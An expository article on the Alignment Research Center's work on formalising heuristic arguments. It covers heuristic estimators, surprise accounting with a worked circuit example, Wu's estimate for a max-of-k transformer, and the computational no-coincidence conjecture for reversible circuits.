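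Christiano and colleagues could state two of these requirements only informally, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to a quantity or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. Mathematicians make these judgements by intuition, so the requirements leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

Linearity and respect for proofs together require G to give the same value to any two expressions once it has a proof that they are equal. A proof that X = Y also shows that X − Y and Y − X are both at least 0. Respect for proofs then requires non-negative estimates for both, and by linearity each estimate is minus the other, so both must be 0. This rules out mean propagation, which assigns 1/2 to the bit a and 1/4 to a AND a, even though they are the same bit.

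A program can also respect proofs and still give useless estimates. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best upper and lower bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimate of AB is 1/4, but the program returns 1/2 because the best provable bounds are 0 and 1. It also returns 1/2 for the other three products, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they sum to 1, but the program's estimates sum to 2.

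No known estimator had all six properties, and Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that having them would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. They therefore also proposed a practical test. They would collect many informal arguments that experts find convincing, such as the one for twin primes, and write each in G's formal language. G should then return roughly the accepted value, and keep returning it when other arguments are added, including misleading ones. How closely it should keep to that value depends on the problem. For the chance that SHA-256 can output all zeros, arguments that move the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that moved it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. A program could pass the test by storing the right answers, so the plan included a large private set of test cases.

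The list deliberately does not require every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that would be an attractive property. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and G starts with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. This can happen by bad luck even when people search for arguments fairly, and someone who selects arguments to mislead can usually cause larger errors.

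### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one

G should behave much like a conditional expectation in probability theory. Suppose someone draws a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. An observer who knows only the procedure should put the chance of heads at 1/2. One who also knows p should put it at p, and one who has seen how the coin landed should put it at 0 or 1. Similarly, G(Y | π) is meant to be the best guess at Y by someone who has done only the calculations in π.

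In standard probability theory, an observer is at least as certain of the logical consequences of what they know as of the knowledge itself. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows what √102 means already knows its sixth decimal digit, and so has no use for an estimate of 4.5. The heuristic estimator G must instead efficiently represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't yet done the calculation.

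One way to bring that uncertainty back is to replace a fixed object with a random one and condition on whatever people can prove about the original. Cramér's model does the first step for the primes by replacing them with a random set. But Christiano and colleagues point out that if an argument may condition on any proven property of the primes, it can reach any conclusion. For example, the primes up to N have the property "either this set is exactly the primes up to N, or no two of its members differ by two". For large N, a random set is far less likely to match the primes exactly than to contain no two members that differ by two. Nearly every random set with the property therefore contains no such pairs, which leads to the conclusion that there are no twin primes up to N. A number theorist would dismiss this property as contrived, but G would need a formal rule for doing so.

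Other researchers had already tried to assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements. In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, an algorithm revises its probabilities over time so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues think this work answers a different question, because it mostly concerns coherence and learning from experience, such as predicting whether a statement holds for n after observing whether it holds for the numbers up to n − 1. Such a system wouldn't raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the heuristic argument alone. It would learn to trust arguments of that kind once enough of their predictions had turned out to be right.

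Christiano and colleagues accept that human mathematicians learned to trust heuristic arguments in much this way. They want to write down the rule that people have learned, and they think logical induction could help set the standard for judging candidate rules, though it isn't a candidate itself. This seems reasonable, but it means that G can't rely on the guarantees of logical induction, which concern long-run performance and provide little assurance about any single estimate.

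### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the 2024 paper that introduced the example with the digits of square roots, also requires that G be unable to predict the direction of its own errors. Mean propagation fails this requirement on circuits built only from AND gates. Such a circuit outputs 1 exactly when every input it uses is 1, so each input should contribute one factor of 1/2. Mean propagation instead includes a factor of 1/2 for every path from an input to the output. In the circuit above, a has two paths and b and c have one each, so mean propagation gives 1/16 rather than 1/8. Any error on such a circuit is therefore an underestimate, and a better method would correct for this in its initial estimate.

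Bayesian reasoners have a similar property. Their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold after the next piece of evidence, because if they expected to revise upwards they would do so now. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues first tried to carry this over directly, in a condition they call iterated estimation. If π′ is a subset of the arguments in π, then

G(G(Y | π) | π′) = G(Y | π′).

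When G has only the smaller set, its estimate of what it would return with the larger one should equal its current estimate. In the digits example, the estimate after computing √101 is 90.5. If the next digit is d, the next estimate will be 5 + d + 18 × 4.5 = 86 + d. Before d is computed, its expected value is 4.5, so the expected next estimate is also 90.5.

A second condition, error orthogonality, says that G's errors shouldn't be related to its other estimates. If π₁ and π₂ are both subsets of π, then

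G((Y − G(Y | π)) × G(X | π₁) | π₂) = 0.

Let Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the digit of √101, let π and π₁ both be the calculation of √101, and let π₂ be empty. The error in the estimate of Y is then the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5, and the estimate of X is the digit of √101. With no arguments, there is no reason to connect this error with the estimate of X, so the estimate of their product is 0. If a high digit for √101 went with a low total elsewhere, the estimate of Y should already reflect that.

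Both conditions are hard to use because they concern G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises expressions of this form and returns the required answer, so satisfying it would not show that G's other estimates are sensible. The conditions also give little guidance on what G should return for a simple expression, because even their simplest consequences involve an expression containing G's own code, which nobody has yet.

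Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over many expressions Y, drawn from a stated distribution. For a chosen predictor X, such as a quick partial calculation of Y, the estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − G(Y | π)) × X] = 0.

If X is the constant 1, this means that the errors average to zero. For any other X, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimates can't reduce their mean squared error. Suppose every Y has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate removes the error.

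The definition requires G to stay accurate as more arguments are added. So if two arguments supply different predictors, G has to combine them into an estimate that is accurate for both. The paper also requires self-accuracy, which means that the errors are unrelated to the estimates. Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest mean squared error, meets all these requirements automatically. It was still unclear whether anyone could compute the weights and whether the results would make sense.

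### Two problems that defeat accuracy

The first test was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables, each with mean 0, from their covariances. This matters because linearity takes care of addition in an arithmetic circuit, while multiplication is where estimates go wrong. There is an exact formula. Split the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of those pairs, and add up the results for every possible way of pairing. For four variables, there are three ways, and the answer is

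Cov₁₂Cov₃₄ + Cov₁₃Cov₂₄ + Cov₁₄Cov₂₃.

For twenty variables there are 654,729,075 ways, and the number keeps growing exponentially.

Some large parts of this sum are still easy to compute. If we divide twenty variables into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, the total over all 243 such pairings is the product of five sums of three terms each. A different grouping gives a different partial sum. Each partial sum could serve as an argument about the full sum, and G would need to combine them.

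The right weights depend on how many pairings the partial sums share. In the test distribution, the covariances are independent random numbers, so different pairings contribute uncorrelated terms of equal typical size. For four variables, suppose one argument covers the first and second pairings and another covers the second and third. Adding them would count the second pairing twice, so the best weight for each is 2/3, compared with 1 if they didn't overlap. For large n, the overlap between two easily computed sums may be very hard to count. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that an efficient method for finding the exact weights would also solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm.

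They conjectured, but did not prove, that no efficient estimator can be accurate for itself and for both partial sums in general, so a method more sophisticated than regression might still exist. It is also uncertain whether approximate weights would work. One can estimate the overlaps by sampling pairings, but the number of samples required can grow exponentially when the predictors are nearly redundant. A standard remedy, ridge regression, seems to give estimates that are roughly accurate for each partial sum, though not for themselves.

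The second test shows that an estimator can have to give a bad answer to be accurate, even when the weights are easy to find. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, but computing or even approximating it is infeasible for large matrices. The presumption of independence suggests three estimates. In the 2 × 2 case, these are half the product of the row sums, half the product of the column sums, and one eighth of the square of the total of all entries.

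If the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression weights are 0.8 for the row estimate, 0.8 for the column estimate and −0.4 for the total estimate. For the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), the permanent, the row estimate and the column estimate are all 0, but the total estimate is 2. The regression therefore returns −0.8, even though a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

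For matrices without negative entries, a more natural way to merge the three estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the total estimate. In this example, that gives the correct answer of 0. This method treats the row and column information as independent corrections to the cruder total estimate. However, the merged estimate isn't accurate, in the technical sense, over any natural distribution of matrices, because accurate estimates combine predictors by adding and subtracting them rather than multiplying them.

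Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalise unpredictable errors, but left open what the right way is. The permanent seems more damaging than the computational barrier. The barrier might only mean that G can merge arguments only approximately, but a criterion can't define good reasoning if the sensible estimate fails it and an impossible one passes. Linearity and respect for proofs are still requirements, but they aren't enough, since some estimators satisfy both and still give unreasonable answers.

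Most of the paper's results were a year old when it appeared, and ARC was by then working on a different approach, modeling how the values inside a network vary together and using that model to make estimates. ARC has since developed much of its agenda around the matching sampling principle. This is its conjecture that, given suitable advice about a system's structure, some mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

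### Whether logic and statistics belong in one system

G has to combine steps that a verifier can check, such as showing that two gates share an input, with steps that are only defaults, such as multiplying the remaining probabilities. One researcher spent about three months on a work trial at ARC and left convinced that no single formalism could join the two. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the researcher sets out this objection and then withdraws its central claim.

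Divisibility illustrates the objection. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6. Multiplying gives 1/24, but the true probability of both is 1/12. Every number divisible by 4 or by 6 is even, so evenness has the same role here as the shared bit in the circuit. Among even numbers the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, and multiplying them gives the right answer. But proving that the two events are independent among even numbers amounts to proving that a number is divisible by both 4 and 6 exactly when it is divisible by 12. An assumption of independence is therefore either justified by an ordinary theorem or only a preference for simple models. The researcher saw no reason to infer a common theory from the fact that simple models often do well in both mathematics and statistics.

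A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle changed the researcher's mind. Consider a circuit with 20 input bits and 5 output bits that never outputs 00000. A random function of that size would do this with probability less than one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the behaviour needs an explanation. The circuit's last step might set the final bit to 1. Or the final bit might depend on only three of the inputs. Three bits have eight possible settings, so if that part of the circuit is otherwise like a random function, the bit is always 1 with probability 1/256, which is unremarkable by comparison. Or the circuit might set the final bit to 1 whenever some finite consequence of the Riemann hypothesis holds, and a full explanation would then have to include the truth of that consequence. Explaining such behaviour in general therefore requires both proofs and statistical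 models.

A comment under the post contrasts heuristic arguments with Bayesian updating. Someone who learns only that the circuit never outputs 00000 and updates on that fact ends up with an average over all the possible reasons. A heuristic argument should identify which reason holds in this particular circuit.

This answers the claim that the two kinds of reasoning have nothing to do with each other, but it doesn't guarantee that one algorithm can combine them in every case. The 2024 results show how hard merging becomes even when both arguments are simple. The researcher also expects the most general versions of the no-coincidence principle to fail, because some truths have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a pattern. There is still no single correct presumption of independence, so which parts of a circuit one may treat as unrelated has to be worked out for each circuit.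 The researcher also sketched a proof that, under some assumptions, logic with heuristic arguments added can't be more than ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms. The post doesn't treat this as fatal, since equations in whole numbers can also encode any logical statement, and mathematicians still have useful methods designed for them.

The researcher would like ARC to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems, and considers the twin primes a misleading introduction to the subject. The critic who debated ARC below its 2024 overview made a similar request, using the example of an image classifier that has to deal with the random texture of a cat's fur. Nobody working on heuristic arguments had yet proposed which of the classifier's components to treat as independent when explaining how it does this. ARC's author replied that the research had been moving towards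 looser conceptions of a heuristic explanation. He thought that the most specific conception was probably too specific and that ARC had focused on it too much. He described the paper on iterated expectations as an exception to the trend, since it mostly covered work from 2023.

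## Surprise accounting as a measure of how much is explained

Jacob Hilton, who argued ARC's side in that exchange, told the critic that he saw promise in a looser standard. By this standard, an explanation is good if it removes a lot of surprise while adding little of its own, whether or not it has the formal properties demanded of G. ARC had introduced this measure in June 2024 and called it surprise accounting.

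The surprise of an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024, so their surprise is 10 bits. An event that was certain to happen has a surprise of 0. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their surprises add.

The score of an explanation is the sum of two amounts:

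total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

Surprise accounting adds two amounts, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which comes from everything it requires to be true that there was no reason to expect. The second is how unlikely the fact still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation can therefore score badly by being too elaborate or by leaving too much to chance. Compact proofs involve a similar trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but the two can't be added because length is measured in arithmetic operations and tightness in percentage points.

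ARC says an explanation amounts to full understanding of a model when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. A larger total suggests the explanation has missed something. For example, someone who tries 1,024 random designs and keeps the best has applied 10 bits of optimisation, so it's no surprise if the winner has a property that only one random design in 1,024 has.

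Surprise accounting also settles whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorised facts. If the network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers, a table of them has a surprise of 1,000 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. There is probably no better explanation. But if the answers follow a rule that the network uses, an explanation based on the rule will have a lower total surprise, so the table is no longer good enough.

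### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the measure with a circuit that takes eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs in pairs, through seven AND and OR gates, until one value remains. A final OR gate combines the two values. Some of the wires also have a NOT gate, which reverses the value. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations.

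The accounting starts from a random circuit of the same shape, in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each gate input has a 50% chance of having a NOT gate. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs was as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each adds 1 bit of surprise.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR, which has a surprise of 1 bit because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total for all 256 outputs is 106.25 bits.

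The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in one half has a counterpart in the other. Where the eight inputs enter the circuit, exactly one of each pair of counterparts has a NOT gate. Further in, either both have one or neither does, and the same is true of the two inputs to the final OR. The pattern covers 15 pairs, each with a 1/2 chance of fitting it, so it adds 15 bits to the explanation.

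The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. The values that enter their first gates are exact opposites, so the correlation is −1. If one of two corresponding gates is an AND and the other is an OR, opposite inputs produce opposite outputs. If both gates are the same type, the correlation roughly disappears. Someone who hasn't looked at the types expects each case half the time, so the estimated correlation halves with each layer of gates, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125 at the last OR. That gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, and the correlation lowers the chance of this from 25 percent to about 21.9 percent. The remaining surprise falls by 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits that the pattern added.

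Noting that corresponding gates are always of different types completes the explanation and adds 7 bits for the seven pairs. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "x AND y" is "NOT x OR NOT y", and the negation of "x OR y" is "NOT x AND NOT y". One half of the circuit is therefore exactly the negation of the other. For any input, one of the two halves is TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

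| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The number of bits saved grows quickly with the size of the circuit. For a circuit of this design with n inputs, the full explanation has 3n − 1 bits, while the unexplained surprise is 2ⁿ bits. With 16 inputs, these are 47 bits and 65,536 bits.

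Hilton knows that the accounting can stop at 23 bits because he built the circuit. He chose one half at random, copied and negated it to make the other half, and joined the two with an OR. In a random circuit, the second half would have involved 7 choices between AND and OR and 14 about whether to include a NOT gate. His construction fixed all of these, which accounts for 21 bits. The other 2 bits come from the type of the final gate and the match between the NOT gates on its two inputs. The explanation therefore has as many bits as the selection he applied in building the circuit, and there is no reason to expect a better one unless another pattern arose by chance.

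The best explanation in this case is also a proof, but that doesn't have to be true for every circuit. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

In 2024, ARC hoped to find such explanations automatically. It would set up a general explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, to minimise total surprise. The circuit suggests this could be difficult, because the pattern of NOT gates is essential to the full explanation but improves the total by less than 0.1 bits when added alone. A search that kept only clear improvements could discard it. The order of discovery matters too. After noticing the final OR, someone might notice that the two gates feeding it are of different types and that the NOT gates on its inputs match. This adds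 only 2 bits, and the chance of a FALSE output falls to 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The total is then 79.7 bits, much lower than with the whole pattern of NOT gates.

Hilton had checked every input before he began, which nobody can do with a large network. When a reader raised this, he suggested starting from a fact that sampling can support, such as that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs. We would look for the explanation of this fact with the lowest total surprise, then work out how likely misbehaviour is if that explanation is right. Suppose we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 percent of its inputs. That fact has about 241 bits of surprise without an explanation, so the 23-bit explanation would still easily be the best in the table, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. This inference could fail if the search missed an explanation that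 had lower total surprise and allowed for a few exceptions.

### Comparison with minimum description length

In the same discussion, readers discussed how surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing between hypotheses about a set of data. Under this principle, one chooses the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then to state the data with its help. ARC itself had pointed to the closely related Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for fitting the data badly and for having many adjustable parameters.

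Hilton agreed that the basic idea was the same but said the two methods answer different questions. The data in the circuit example would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The shortest hypothesis that fits them is a circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. If it has to consist of gates, "x OR NOT x" for a single input x will do. This circuit fits the data perfectly, but it is not the one Hilton built, and it doesn't explain why his always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, Hilton's circuit is given, and the explanation has to come from its gates.

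The difference matters for neural networks. A short rule that reproduces a network's answers on every test could be the best description of those answers even if the network computes them differently. The rule would then be a poor guide to what the network does on an unfamiliar input.

### An estimate for a trained network

Hilton designed his circuit to have a short explanation. Surprise accounting is much harder for a trained network, whose weights nobody designed that way, as the example ARC released alongside the circuit shows. In that example, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) studied a transformer trained to return the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. Gross and colleagues wrote their compact proofs for transformers trained on the same task. Wu's version has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, and Wu estimated the average probability that the network assigns to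 the right answer.

His method follows whole distributions through the network, not just averages. It divides each distribution into ten equally probable bins and stores the mean of each bin. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of bin means, sorts the results, and groups them into ten new bins. With one bin per distribution, this would be mean propagation, the method that went wrong on the three-input circuit.

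The network gives each of the ten numbers an attention score and converts these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. It then scores the 64 possible answers by adding up each number's contribution, weighted by its share. Wu treats each possible maximum separately, which lets him compute the distributions of the attention scores exactly, apart from rounding from the bins.

He first presumes independence when he converts scores into shares, treating the scores of the nine smaller numbers as independent draws from one distribution, even though no number can appear twice. Each answer's score is then a sum of four terms, which come from the largest number, the other nine, the number in the last position, and the position itself. He treats these terms as independent of each other, and a number's share of attention as independent of what it contributes. These presumptions can't be exactly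 right. For example, the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for the maximum leaves less for the other nine.

The estimate took about three seconds on Wu's computer. With n possible numbers, inputs of length k, and b bins, the running time grows in proportion to

n³ + n² log k · b² log b.

Longer inputs therefore add very little work, while the number of possible inputs grows roughly as nᵏ.

For the trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. Any argument that identified how the network works would probably give a value close to 1, so this match is less impressive than it looks. Wu's estimate of the average error, 0.00008, is a fifth below the true 0.00010. He also tested the method on 100 copies of the network, each with random noise added to every parameter. These estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more bins consistently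 lowered the estimate in the five noisy copies where he tried this, so some of the excess may come from using only ten bins.

Wu's method has few parts he could have adjusted to fit the answers, and he didn't use its performance to decide how to change it, so the agreement is evidence that the argument captures something about the network. But sampling would have been more efficient for the noisy copies. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of 400 random runs has a typical error of at most 0.5/√400 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A network this small can complete 400 runs in well under a second.

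An estimate can be very close to the truth without amounting to full understanding. Wu hadn't calculated the total surprise of his argument, but strongly suspected that it was over budget. He took the budget to be the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have produced, which he thought corresponded roughly to the number of parameters, 8,512 for this network. His argument multiplies the network's matrices to get three 64 × 64 tables, which contain 12,288 numbers in total. If every entry counted as a separate fact, the explanation would contain more facts than the network has parameters. Wu proposed predicting how each result should be distributed before computing it, and counting only the departure from that prediction as surprise. He wasn't sure that this would bring the total within the budget.

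### What the count depends on

The probabilities in Hilton's example come from the assumption that AND and OR gates are equally likely. Hilton called this choice somewhat arbitrary when a reader asked why the final OR added only 1 bit. If the circuit's designer instead used OR for nine gates out of ten, the final OR would add only 0.15 bits. But two corresponding gates would be of different types only 18 percent of the time, so each such pair would add about 2.5 bits instead of 1, and the full explanation would total about 32.5 bits.

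The number of bits needed to select such a circuit would rise by the same amount, so the explanation would still count as full understanding, as long as both numbers use the same baseline. But a total is meaningful only relative to a baseline, and nobody has settled on one for neural networks. Hilton wanted to allow explanations that combine several baselines, and perhaps some based on a subjective sense of what is likely that doesn't correspond to any precise probability distribution. Minimum description length has a similar weakness, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it.

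Counting the bits of optimisation is harder. Hilton could do it because he had made every choice himself, but training adjusts all of a network's weights in many small steps. The storage size of the weights gives an upper limit, but it may be far too high. Wu notes that the budget should be smaller if a model's behaviour doesn't depend much on the exact values of its parameters. Suppose a weight takes up 16 bits but would work equally well anywhere in a quarter of its range. Training then needed only 2 bits of selection to find a suitable value, so a budget of 16 would allow 14 bits of unexplained coincidence. With a billion such weights, the excess would be 14 billion bits, and an explanation could pass as complete while missing a great deal of the network's structure. Even for a network of ten parameters, ARC says only that its tally of about 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation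 that selected the network.

The rules for counting are also partly informal. ARC described the surprise of an explanation as the number of times it "just 'worked out' for no apparent reason". A reader found this unclear, and Hilton agreed that, for the circuit, counting the things that must be true of it was clearer. He had included "for no apparent reason" because some checks are redundant. If we have already explained what one part of a circuit outputs, checking that output in a particular case should add no surprise.

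To decide which checks are redundant, though, we need to know how likely each result was given what we had already established. The hypothetical estimator G is supposed to calculate this. People can do it by hand for a small circuit if they agree on the probabilities, but surprise accounting can't make up for the lack of a general estimator. Hilton acknowledged in 2024 that much of the accounting was still somewhat ambiguous or informal, and that a paper then in preparation would leave the core issue unresolved. The critic of ARC's overview thought highly of surprise accounting as a way to measure what remains surprising, given an interpretation of a system and good assumptions about which parts are independent. But the critic also objected that it doesn't explain how to find the interpretation or the assumptions.

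### Why ARC now looks at error and computation

By 2026, ARC still defined full understanding by surprise accounting but increasingly judged its methods by their mean squared error for a given amount of computation. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. Measuring it requires only the estimates, the true values and the running time, so researchers don't have to choose a baseline or work out how much optimisation went into training. It also allows a direct comparison with sampling, which is the subject of the matching sampling principle.

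The change also suits ARC's intended applications. Someone who wants to know the probability of a catastrophe needs an accurate estimate that doesn't take too much computation, even if the argument behind it has more bits than the training that produced the network. ARC generally expects matching the accuracy of sampling to be easier than full understanding, though it still finds sampling hard to match.

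A single estimate can be close by luck, so the error has to be an average over many networks. It is better to get these by training the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points, but adding noise to the weights of one network takes less compute. Wu did this with enough noise to change the accuracy significantly, so that a method that always guessed "almost perfect" would do badly on the noisy copies, even though it would do well on the original network.

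Surprise accounting gives no credit for sampling, while an accuracy score does. Running Hilton's circuit on 100 of its 256 inputs would give the right estimate, since every run outputs TRUE. But under surprise accounting, each of those results has a surprise of 1 bit and the other 156 outputs are still unexplained, so the total stays at 256 bits. ARC loses this advantage by using an accuracy score, so to keep its goal of explaining networks, it has to rule out sampling separately by requiring that the estimate be mechanistic.

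## Does every surprising structure have an explanation?

Surprise accounting is a way to score explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. A network might do something extremely unlikely without any pattern in its weights that accounts for it. ARC is betting that this doesn't happen, and its main reason comes from pure mathematics.

### Gowers's principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why he and his colleagues are so sure of things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is that π is a normal number, which means that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. Gowers's argument for normality, which falls well short of a proof, is that any bias in the digits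 would have a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. When he wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits and no bias had appeared.

The first step relies on what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The reason can be well hidden. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, less than a trillionth away from a whole number. Someone who knew nothing else about this number would think that extremely unlikely. But advanced number theory gives a series for it that begins with the whole number 640,320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

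Smaller coincidences don't need an explanation. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime. Only about 7 percent of numbers in that range are prime, but this is just luck. He also limits the principle to natural statements, roughly those that can be stated without arbitrary constants, because anyone free to invent artificial statements could produce as many coincidences as they liked.

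The no-coincidence principle differs from ordinary induction. If 11 percent of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would suggest that 3s stay overrepresented in later digits. The principle would imply only that the excess has a reason, and that reason might not apply to later digits.

### ARC's conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that some researchers shared this intuition and others didn't, and that it was hard to argue about anything so informal. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a precise version for circuits, which ARC's researchers had formulated in 2023.

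The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one, so that its output always determines its input. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verifier V, a program that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

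- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Polynomial here means that the time or length is at most a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. V(C, π) = 1 means that V accepts. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the n final zeros into ones, and the advice can consist of this observation.

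To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20, so that the circuit has 60 bits, and treat the circuit as a random permutation of its possible inputs. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. Each has a chance of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we'd expect about a million such outputs. If the inputs are roughly independent, the chance of getting none at all is about one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. For general n it is

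(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

ARC suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers. Each layer has n gates, and each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits. If circuits could have property P only by luck, we wouldn't expect any of them to have it. Yet some do, including one that flips every bit, so the true proportion is far higher than the estimate. ARC infers that any circuit with property P has some special structure that gives it the property, and conjectures that a short string of advice can always express this structure.

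### Why reversible circuits

ARC's first version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always returns 1. This version had two flaws. Deep random circuits of this kind mostly return the same bit whatever the input, so always returning 1 isn't surprising. V could also ignore the advice and test the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never return all zeros. This fixed the second flaw, because finding an input that makes the circuit return all zeros could take an infeasible number of runs, but the first flaw remained.

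In a reversible circuit, different inputs always produce different outputs, so the circuit can't compute a constant function. Complexity theorists conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are practically indistinguishable from random permutations. The choice of gates still matters. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, maps three zeros to three zeros, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates would map all zeros to all zeros and could never have property P. V could then reject every circuit, and the conjecture would be trivially true. Drawing each gate from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits avoids this.

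### Why 99 percent

The 99 percent condition is there because a perfect verifier would imply that NP = coNP, which is implausible. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The question of whether a circuit lacks property P is in NP, because an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros is a certificate. There is no obvious certificate that a circuit has property P, because that is a claim about all 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros.

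ARC shows how hard this question is by turning any ordinary circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, into a reversible one. The new circuit takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1 it changes nothing, and if D(x) = 0 it flips every bit of z. When z is all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never returns 1. (ARC's text mistakenly reverses the two cases, but this doesn't affect its conclusion.) Determining whether D ever returns 1 is a classic hard problem. If there were always a short certificate when it never does, every problem in coNP would have short certificates too. A verifier that was right about every circuit would therefore imply that NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

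Allowing mistakes on 1 percent of random circuits makes V's task much easier. V only has to detect structure that could produce property P and that random circuits rarely have, rather than establish that a circuit has P. For example, the circuits built from D all leave the first two blocks unchanged, which almost no random circuit does, so V can accept all of them without determining whether D ever returns 1.

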